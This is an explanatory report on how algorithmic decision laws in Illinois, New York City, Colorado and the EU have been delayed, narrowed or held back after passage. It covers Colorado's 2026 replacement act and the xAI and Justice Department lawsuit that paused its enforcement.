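# Why algorithmic decision laws are delayed, narrowed or weakly enforced after they pass

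## What are algorithmic decision laws, and what can happen to them after passage?

An algorithmic decision law sets duties for those who make or use software that decides, or helps decide, important matters about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan, a flat or insurance cover. The usual concern is discrimination, because a tool that ranks job applicants can favour one sex or race without anyone intending it. Illinois passed one of the earliest of these laws in 2019, New York City followed in 2021, and Colorado and the European Union passed much broader ones in 2024. Three of the four began to apply to hiring later than legislators had planned, or do not yet apply to it. Colorado replaced its act with a narrower one before any of the original duties had applied.

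### One rejection under four laws

Suppose a woman applies for a job in a call centre, and the employer asks her to record video answers to a few questions. Software rented from a vendor scores her recording 58 out of 100. The employer invites only applicants who score at least 70 to an in-person interview, so she gets a rejection email. The legal duties that the employer and the vendor have to her depend on where the job is.

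If the job is in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, in the Illinois Compiled Statutes (2023), requires the employer to tell each applicant before she records a video that artificial intelligence may analyse it, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain her consent. Telling applicants that software is involved is a notice duty, and all four laws contain some version of it. If she asks the employer to delete the video, it must do so within 30 days. Because this employer relies solely on the software to choose whom to meet, it must also report to a state department every year the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invites, those it does not invite, and those it hires. The act gives her no right to learn why she scored 58.

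New York City's Local Law 144 applies to what it calls automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. The employer's main duty is a bias audit, in which an independent auditor tests whether a tool favours some groups over others. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the employer must have the tool audited every year for differences by race and gender and post the report on its website. Suppose 40 of every 100 men clear the cut-off and 28 of every 100 women do. The women's rate is then 70 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent that American employment practice treats as a warning sign. However, Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes this figure has complied and can keep using the tool. The employer must also tell applicants that an AEDT will analyse their applications. The civil penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.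 The law places no duties on the vendor.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually known as the Colorado AI Act, divided duties between the developer, the firm that makes a system, and the deployer, the firm that uses it on people. In the call-centre case those are the vendor and the employer. The duties covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one on access to such things as work, credit, housing, education, insurance or health care. Developer and deployer would both have had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The employer would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the harm a system could do and how the firm limits it. A new assessment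 would have been due every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The rejected applicant would have received the principal reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, to a human reviewer where technically feasible.

None of those requirements ever took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced them with rules on automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, for decisions made from 1 January 2027. The employer will have to give notice that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, it will have to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct her data and to have a human review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The vendor will have to give the employer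 documentation on the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The new act contains no duty of care and does not require an impact assessment.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. It places heavier duties on the developer, which it calls the provider, than on the employer. Before selling the tool, the provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and assess whether it conforms to the act. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that the system is in use. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

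An applicant rejected this way in the first week of December 2026 could therefore invoke one of the four laws in Chicago or New York, but not yet in Denver or Paris. Ordinary discrimination law protects her in all four cities.

### From signature to first penalty

After legislators pass a law, several steps remain before the first fine, and the law can be delayed, narrowed or weakened at nearly every one.

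A governor can sign an algorithmic decision law and start work on cutting it back almost at once. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act on 17 May 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that, on signing, he objected to the act's "complex compliance regime" and called for amendments, and that he soon formed a working group to draft them.

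The next stage is entry into force, when the text becomes law. The application date, from which a particular duty binds, can be later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans on the worst practices applied only from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, with the high-risk rules due a year later. In Colorado's 2026 act, the clauses that direct the attorney general to write rules took effect when the act was signed, and nearly everything else takes effect on 1 January 2027.

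The time between a law's passage and its start date allows the detailed requirements to be written. In rulemaking, an agency writes binding detail under a statute, usually after public comment. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). In the EU, much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a firm following them a legal presumption of compliance. When the standards for high-risk systems ran late, legislators postponed the start date.

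An agency can also change a law's reach at this stage through the definitions it writes. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued final rules in April 2023, after two rounds of rulemaking and two postponements. Under those rules, a tool is an AEDT only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule other conclusions. The call-centre software qualifies, but it would have fallen outside the law if the employer had given equal weight to the score and a recruiter's reading of the CV.

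After the application date, someone has to investigate possible breaches. *Null Compliance* describes a system in New York that depends on complaints, in which the department has no legal power to look for breaches on its own and applicants can rarely tell whether a tool is in scope. An investigation may not lead promptly to a penalty, because some laws include a cure period, during which a violator can correct a breach and avoid punishment. Colorado's is 60 days, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Illinois's video interview act contains no penalty and names no enforcer.

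The delays at these later steps add up, most clearly in Colorado. On 27 April 2026, in a suit by xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, a federal magistrate judge granted a motion that the attorney general had joined. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the order bars the attorney general from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on an injunction that xAI plans to seek. The order also covers the replacement act. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its motion for the injunction, and by mid-November it had not done so.

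If the attorney general adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI files on 29 January, and the judge refuses the injunction on 28 February, the protected period would end on 14 March. An employer that broke the law on 15 March and received notice that day would have until 14 May to fix the breach. The attorney general could therefore first sue over an ordinary breach about three years after Polis signed the original act.

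### How to count delay, narrowing and weak enforcement

Delay means that a law starts to apply, or to be enforced, later than the date set at passage. It is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure because it can be counted in months. Colorado's legislature first moved the start date of its law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The replacement act then moved it to 1 January 2027, for a total delay of eleven months, not counting any effect of the court order. The EU postponed its rules for hiring software by sixteen months, through an amending regulation that entered into force six days before the old date. New York's law started about six months late, while Illinois's started on time.

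An announcement of leniency does not count as delay. Colorado's attorney general has said that his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but the law's duties still begin on 1 January. If the office then ignores well-documented breaches, that counts as weak enforcement. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) correctly objected that the attorney general's statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. He also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

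Narrowing means a change after passage that removes duties or reduces the systems or firms covered. Identifying it requires comparing the texts, and a single amendment can remove some provisions and add others. Colorado's 2026 act dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessment, and it removed legal services from the list of consequential decisions. It also extended protection to some people who live outside Colorado but seek a job or service there. The act still narrowed the law overall, because the duties it dropped were the most demanding ones.

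Cooley reports that the EU's amending regulation exempted AI-enabled machinery from most of the high-risk rules and eased some paperwork for mid-sized companies, but also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. For hiring tools, the main change was to the date the rules apply. New York's statute covered tools that "substantially assist" a decision but didn't define the phrase, so one can read the department's rule defining an AEDT either as narrowing the law or as giving it its first definite meaning.

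Weak enforcement means few investigations or penalties despite evidence of violations. The definition requires such evidence because a law that everyone obeys also produces no fines. A law cannot be weakly enforced before it applies, so the term does not yet cover Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk rules.

That evidence is hard to get. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in New York and found that 18 (about 5 per cent) had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an AEDT, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope, so the study could not measure how many employers broke the law. It gives good reason to suspect weak enforcement but does not establish it. In Illinois, the absence of penalties is not evidence of how employers behave, because the act provides for none.

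### The four laws in early December 2026

| Law | Passed | Original application date | Present application date | Legal state | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | 2019 | 1 January 2020 | Unchanged; added duty to report race and ethnicity since 1 January 2022 | In force | No penalty or enforcer in the text |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Late 2021 | 1 January 2023 | July 2023 | In force | No complaints known to the *Null Compliance* researchers when they published in 2024 |
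| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), replaced by SB 26-189 | May 2024; replacement May 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027, for the replacement | Original repealed before it applied; court order holds back enforcement of the replacement | None; no duty binds yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk AI systems | 2024 | 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools; 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Act in force; high-risk rules postponed | None; no high-risk duty binds yet |

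Most of these laws are in the table because they ran into trouble, so three delays out of four is not an estimate of how often governments delay algorithmic decision laws in general. An estimate would need a list of every such law passed in the same years, including any that started on time and drew little attention. That list would include California's privacy rules on ADMT, which take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

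## Why did Colorado replace its AI Act before it took effect?

Colorado replaced its 2024 act because the officials best placed to defend it had promised, within weeks of its signing, to change it. The debate over what should replace it lasted almost two years. The hardest question was whether the firm that sold the software, the firm that used it, or both should pay when an automated decision breaks the law. Legislators nearly reached a deal in August 2025 but could not agree on this question, so they delayed the start date instead. They settled it in May 2026 with a statute that dropped most of the precautions the 2024 act had required.

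### What the 2024 act required

The core of Senate Bill 24-205 was a duty of reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, intent was not necessary. The gap between men's and women's pass rates could have counted even if the call-centre employer never meant to favour men. Firms had to take reasonable care against risks they knew of or could have foreseen, but they did not have to guarantee equal results.

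"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and much of the act told firms how to show they had met it. A firm that followed the listed steps, and any rules the attorney general added, would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to prove that it had not.

The vendor of the call-centre software mostly had to produce documents. It had to give employers a summary of the tool's training data and known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done to address it. It also had to publish a statement of the high-risk systems it sold. If it discovered that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer.

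The employer had more to do. Its risk management programme had to set out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination, and would be judged against recognised frameworks such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its impact assessment had to state the tool's purpose, analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination, list the tool's input data and outputs, and describe how the employer monitored it. The employer also had to review each system every year and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of finding it. Employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from the programme and the assessment if they did not train the tool on their own data and met other conditions.

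The act's second protection let a firm defeat a suit by the attorney general if it had found and fixed its own violation, for example through internal review or adversarial testing, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Both protections applied only in suits by the attorney general. The act gave applicants no right to sue under it, and firms could not have used either protection against an applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

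### Promises to amend

The legislature passed the bill in four weeks, on divided votes. Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's author, introduced it on 10 April 2024. The Senate passed it 23–11, the House passed it 41–22, and the Senate approved the final text 28–7 on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Governor Polis signed it nine days later with the understanding that legislators would revise it before it took effect, Governing reports. One of his objections was that it held companies responsible for unintentional discrimination. The definition did cover unintentional discrimination, though the reasonable-care standard softened that responsibility a good deal. In June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised changes. From then on, firms had good reason to doubt that the duties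 would ever apply as written.

Much of the opposition came after the vote. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted by PYMNTS, recalled that critics first attacked the bill as "incredibly business-friendly", but that start-ups and venture investors turned against it almost as soon as it passed. A task force recommended amendments, and Rodriguez introduced a set of them in the 2025 regular session as *Senate Bill 25-318* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). It failed because technology firms and investors could not agree with consumer and labour groups. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a last-minute attempt to postpone the start date also failed, so it remained 1 February 2026.

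### Five days in August 2025

Polis called a special session, which opened on 21 August 2025, mainly to address a budget gap of about $750 million. He added the AI act to the agenda against Rodriguez's wishes. Senator Mark Baisley proposed repealing the act, but a committee rejected his bill 3–2 on the first day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Representative Michael Carter, a Democrat, ran a competing bill with industry backing that would have delayed the act's start to October 2026.

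Rodriguez's proposal, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), would have replaced the 2024 act and dropped its duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. An employer would instead have had to tell each applicant beforehand that it was using an algorithmic decision system, and within 30 days send her a list of up to twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the output. She could have inspected and corrected the data. The bill would also have made the developer and the deployer "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the system's use had facilitated.

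Suppose the call-centre applicant sues for sex discrimination and wins $100,000. The court finds the employer 80 per cent at fault, for using a cut-off it never checked, and the vendor 20 per cent at fault. Colorado normally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so if the employer has gone bankrupt, she collects $20,000 from the vendor. Under the clause's joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $100,000 from the vendor, which would then have to pursue the employer for its $80,000 share.

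The argument for the clause is that the vendor knows how the tool works and the applicant doesn't, so the applicant should not bear the loss when one of the two firms cannot pay. Against this, a vendor with 500 customers would be liable for the conduct of all 500, and the clause covered violations of any law, not only discrimination law.

Before the special session, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the state labour federation and the worker-rights group Towards Justice warned legislators in a joint brief that weakening or delaying the act would hurt consumers and workers, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Yet on the first day, a wide range of consumer, health care and labour groups backed Rodriguez's bill even though it rolled back the rules against discrimination, as Miller (2025) reported in *Revamped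 Colorado AI Act advances in special legislative session*. Joint liability probably explains much of this support. The 2024 act required precautions that only the attorney general could enforce, while the new bill required fewer precautions but made vendors jointly liable for any discrimination judgment that an applicant won in her own lawsuit.

The bill's majority was thin. It passed the business committee 4–3 on Thursday, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025), and the appropriations committee by the same margin on Sunday. The Colorado General Assembly recorded Judy Amabile, a Democrat, among the votes against it in appropriations.

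On Sunday night top Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. The Colorado Sun describes the parties as consumer advocates, some in the technology industry, and others, while Rodriguez listed business, consumer advocates, labour and educators. Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* reports that the framework would have simplified the disclosures further, kept the right to correct data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

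By Monday morning it was collapsing over liability. The business news site The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes the collapse to an amendment Rodriguez introduced late on Sunday. The amendment created joint and several liability and removed "safe-harbor" language, which shields a firm from liability if it meets set conditions.

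The first half of that account gets the timing wrong. Joint liability was in the bill as introduced and remained in the Colorado General Assembly's text after committee amendments, so it was not new on Sunday night. The removal of the safe harbour may well have been new. Rodriguez's bill had already dropped both protections in the 2024 act, so the safe harbour was probably a defence for vendors whose customers misused the tool. Under that defence, a vendor escaped joint liability if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse and had either forbidden it or could not have foreseen it. If a vendor's contract forbade customers to reject anyone on the score alone and the call-centre employer did so anyway, the defence could protect the vendor. If the amendment deleted that defence, the vendor could have owed the full $100,000 for conduct it had prohibited.

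The technology industry walked away from the proposed deal, and the state's main business lobby sided with it. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the changes would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system and raised legal risks for all businesses. Technology leaders warned that AI development would move to other states. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software makers, said the deal "fell short". Titone, the House sponsor of both the 2024 act and the rewrite, said the companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make". Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) quotes a statement in which Rodriguez wrote that the industry had decided overnight it "would rather return to SB24-205".

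Because his bill could not pass the Senate, Rodriguez replaced its contents on Monday with a change of date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), as it left the Senate, only changes 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 throughout the old act. It passed the Senate 32–2. Titone took her name off the bill and voted against it in the House appropriations committee, which approved it 8–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

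The industry had chosen the law that was stricter on paper, since the 2024 act required risk programmes and impact assessments that the rejected deal did not. The choice makes sense if the industry expected that the act would never apply in that form. It had grounds to expect this, because the governor, the attorney general and the act's own author all wanted it changed. School boards and school executives gave legislators another reason for delay by saying they could not afford to comply by February. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* cites an Axios Denver count of some 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill.

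### The settlement of May 2026

A working group drafted a new framework in March 2026, and legislators introduced it as Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. They had less than two months before the old act's duties began on 30 June, and xAI had sued in April to block those duties. The Senate passed the bill 34–1 on 7 May, the House passed an amended version 57–6 on 9 May, and the Senate approved the House's changes 34–1 on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

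The signed act's sponsors are perhaps better evidence of a compromise than the vote margins. The Colorado General Assembly lists Titone, who had refused to put her name to the delay; Baisley, who had proposed repeal; and Carter, who had carried the industry's preferred bill.

The new act settles the dispute of August 2025 mostly in the vendors' favour. In a discrimination suit over an automated decision, courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each firm's share of responsibility, and the act creates no new joint and several liability. In the $100,000 case, the vendor again owes $20,000. It owes nothing under this section if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor did not intend, document, market or contract for. For that exemption, the August bill also required the vendor to show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

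The act helps applicants by stating explicitly that a developer may be liable under the state's discrimination laws, which removes an argument that only the employer made the decision. It also voids contract clauses that make one firm cover damages for the other's discriminatory acts. Without that rule, a large vendor could use its standard contract to pass its $20,000 to the employer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of the rule. The act still lets firms insure against such damages.

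Colorado passed the replacement before the 2024 act took effect, but the clause repealing the old duties takes effect only on 1 January 2027, along with most of the new act. Read literally, the old duties therefore began on 30 June 2026 and run until the end of the year. This has had no practical consequence, since only the attorney general, Weiser, could enforce them and he had confirmed that he would not do so over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

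### The two acts, duty by duty

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None; ordinary discrimination law still applies | Cut |
| Risk management programme | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | None | Cut |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None | Cut |
| Yearly review for discrimination | Deployers | None | Cut |
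| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Cut |
| Public statement of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | None | Cut |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Training data, limitations, bias testing and mitigation | Intended uses, training data, limitations, instructions for use and review | Kept, without the bias testing |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public posting is enough | Kept, loosened |
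| Explanation of a rejection | Principal reasons, data used and its sources | Description of the decision and the software's role; data details on request | Kept, weakened |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, opinions or predictions | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable; reviewer must meet set criteria | Kept, reworked |
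| Notice of material updates | No general duty | Developers must tell deployers | Added |
| Record-keeping | Deployers' impact assessments, for three years after last use | Developers and deployers, at least three years | Extended |
| Division of liability | Not addressed | By relative fault; no indemnity for a firm's own discrimination | Added |

Nearly everything the legislature cut was work a firm would have done before any applicant complained, and nearly everything it kept applies to a particular decision about a particular person. *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, by IAPP editor Duball, describes the change as a move from a risk-based framework to disclosure. The new act doesn't require an employer to find out that its tool passes 28 women for every 40 men. The employer can still lose a discrimination suit over the gap if someone else discovers it.

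The new act also drops an applicant's right to the principal reasons for her rejection. If she asks, she learns the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Only the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score.

The new act requires human review where it is commercially reasonable, while the 2024 act required it where technically feasible. Having a person review a file is almost always technically feasible, so the old condition would have excused few employers. The new one could excuse more. An employer that rejects 4,000 applicants a year, and receives review requests from a tenth of them at half an hour each, faces 200 hours of work, and the statute does not settle whether that is reasonable. The new act is stricter about what counts as human review, which the 2024 act never defined. It requires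 a trained reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, who looks at the primary evidence and does not simply defer to the software.

The new act also widened coverage in some places and narrowed it in others. It dropped the exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff, so a small firm that uses a covered tool owes the same notices as a large one. It exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except in hiring, though they must give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions on financial assistance. Creditors can rely on the notices they already send under federal law if those also meet the Colorado requirements. The new act omits the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but a separate 2026 chatbot act contains a version of it.

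### Rules still unfinished

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to write rules on what an explanation after a rejection must contain and on how correction and human review will work. He may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision, which is the test for whether the act covers the software. Until the rules are final, an employer can post the notice but cannot be sure what its rejection letters must say.

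The rulemaking timetable was tight from the start and then slipped. Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July and filed a first draft on 11 August. It promised those who commented by 4 September a revised draft by 23 September. The revision came out on 6 October, less than three weeks before the 26 October hearing, when written comments were also due to close. The office then had a little over nine weeks to finish the rules by the statutory deadline. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had adopted them.

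Weiser cannot grant the extra preparation time that the US Chamber of Commerce has requested, because the legislature fixed the dates for both the rules and the duties. But he has said that enforcement will focus on the worst violations at first. This is reassuring for an employer that sends a clumsy explanation in good faith in February 2027. The act already makes a similar distinction, since knowing violators can lose their chance to correct a breach before a penalty.

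This reassurance may not last. Weiser has served two terms and could not seek a third in a row, so a new attorney general takes office in January 2027, within weeks of the date the duties begin. The new attorney general can set different priorities.

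## How have courts and the federal government held back state AI laws?

Since 27 April 2026, a court order has barred the Colorado attorney general's office from enforcing the 2024 act or its replacement. The order came from a lawsuit by xAI, which the federal government joined, and Colorado agreed to it. No judge has decided whether any part of either act is unconstitutional. The order will still be in place when the next attorney general takes office.

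### What xAI claimed

xAI sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, almost twelve weeks before the 2024 act was due to begin. Grok is a general-purpose language model, but in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that it would still count as a high-risk system, because customers use it to screen CVs and process mortgage documents. It said it faced penalties of $20,000 per violation.

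The case stopped before Colorado's answer was due on 12 June, so the state has not replied to the claims in court. HR Dive (2026) reported that Weiser's office also declined to comment on the suit. The replies below come from the act's supporters, its text and earlier case law.

xAI's main claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It argued that choosing training data and tuning a model are forms of expression, like designing a video game. The duty of reasonable care against discrimination would have forced it to change those choices. The duty also depended on content, since it covered outputs used in decisions on jobs or loans but not outputs on protein folding. And the act exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI called favouring one viewpoint. Courts usually strike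 down laws that regulate speech by content unless the state shows that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. xAI said that Colorado could simply enforce its existing discrimination laws.

Separately, xAI challenged the disclosure duties on free speech grounds. Courts often let governments require plain factual statements in advertising, but xAI argued that a report on "algorithmic discrimination" is not advertising and makes a firm take sides in a political dispute.

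The sponsors answered that the act governs consequential decisions, according to Particle.news' *xAI Sues Colorado to Block AI Law Before June 30 Start*. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* cites the National Association of Attorneys General, which similarly describes the law as aimed at systems that make predictions about people, not at generative ones such as ChatGPT. This reply is strong for the call-centre software, whose score of 58 works like an employment test result, but weaker for Grok, because the same model that ranks CVs also writes essays. Even so, xAI probably overstated what the act demanded. A developer could have taken a good deal of care by testing the model, documenting its limits and telling customers not to use it to reject applicants.

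Two more claims rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between states. It stops a state from directly regulating business elsewhere or placing a burden on interstate trade that far outweighs any local benefit. The act protected every Colorado resident, wherever the decision took place. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok for a medical decision. It also argued that the act's benefits were speculative because legislators had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating.

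The main obstacle to these claims is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. xAI concedes in its complaint that effects in other states do not by themselves make a law invalid. The act also covered only developers that did business in Colorado, and xAI says it has customers there. The example of the travelling patient is a better argument, but a court could block the act in that situation and leave the rest in force.

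xAI argued that the act violated due process because it was too vague to give fair notice. The act covered "any use" of AI to generate "any content" that served as a basis for a consequential decision. On that wording, xAI argued, a judge who had software list law clerk applicants' names, schools and grades in a spreadsheet would be using a high-risk system. This is a fair criticism of the definition. The attorney general could have narrowed it by rule, but he had not started writing any rules. The complaint about "reasonable care" is less persuasive, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations.

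The last claim was that the diversity exemption violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states can classify people by traits such as race or sex. The federal government adopted and extended this argument.

### The Justice Department's argument

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene in the case as a party with its own complaint. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day, and Weiser did not object. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. That probably explains why the department argued only equal protection and left the free speech and interstate commerce claims to xAI.

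Its first count concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool disadvantages one group without anyone intending it. The department argued that a duty to prevent such impact compels firms to discriminate on purpose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the call centre for 68 interview slots, and the software passes 40 men and 28 women. To raise the women's selection rate to at least 80 per cent of the men's, the employer must give three of the men's slots to women, leaving 37 men and 31 women. If it reassigns those slots by sex, it intentionally discriminates against three men. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) warns that this theory could limit bias rules well beyond Colorado if courts accept it.

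However, the act did not require the employer to swap candidates. It prohibited only "unlawful" impact and required reasonable care, not equal results. If the software marks down quiet voices, and volume has nothing to do with the job, the employer can remove that feature and narrow the gap without looking at anyone's sex. Federal employment law has also recognised disparate impact claims for decades. xAI relies on this in its complaint, arguing that Colorado's act was unnecessary because federal statutes already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If the department is right that a duty to prevent unintended impact compels discrimination, those statutes compel it too.

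In its second count, the department argued that the diversity exemption authorised intentional discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) focused mainly on this claim when it announced the case, and an official condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The exemption would probably have been the hardest part of the act to defend. Colorado's best answer was that it covered only widening a pool of people, for example by advertising a job in more places, and not choosing among them.

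### The pause that both sides requested

On the day of the intervention, xAI and Weiser asked the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the act, and the federal government filed a similar joint motion. They noted that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the federal version three days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he found that a stay would save the parties money, hurt nobody outside the case and serve the public interest. He did not assess the constitutional claims.

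The order permanently bars the attorney general from acting against anyone over violations in the protected period, although *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the stay as protecting xAI. If an employer sends no explanations to the applicants it rejects in January 2027, the attorney general cannot penalise it for that month, even if the judge refuses xAI's injunction in March. The employer still has a legal duty to send the explanations, and an applicant can still sue it under ordinary discrimination law.

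The order extends to any replacement for the 2024 act "enacted during this legislative session". That probably includes Senate Bill 26-189, because the expected rewrite was the reason the parties had asked for the pause. A lawyer could still argue that the order does not cover the bill, since Polis signed it the day after the session was due to end.

The protected period ends soon after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its rules to request one. Bloomberg Government and HR Dive reported that a new statute would also start the 28-day period, which would have given xAI until 11 June, but the court's order ties the deadline to the rules alone.

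The order sets no final date. If xAI never files, the attorney general will probably have to ask the court to lift the stay. Because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, the order will bind his successor too.

As of mid-November 2026, the latest docket entry was a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October, and no court had ruled on the merits of xAI's claims or the Justice Department's. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supports state AI laws, the new act removes many of the challenged provisions and could make some or all of the claims moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide. The new act has no duty of care, so most of what xAI's main speech claim and the department's first count challenged is gone. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the documentation duties or the act's reach beyond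 Colorado.

### Pressure from Washington

President Trump had singled out Colorado's law four months before the suit. His executive order of 11 December 2025 said that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. It also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Cooper and colleagues had found no such list by 29 April. They also noted that the Justice Department did not tie the Colorado intervention to the task force's work on interstate commerce in either its announcement or its complaint, though the order may well have prompted the intervention.

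An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally needs an act of Congress. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. EPIC reports that forty attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed the moratorium, but Polis supported it. It could have suspended the Colorado act that Polis had signed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

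In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that again asked for national rules, warning that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". By late April, legislative efforts to preempt state laws had still not succeeded, according to Cooper and colleagues. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that there was still no federal AI law in October.

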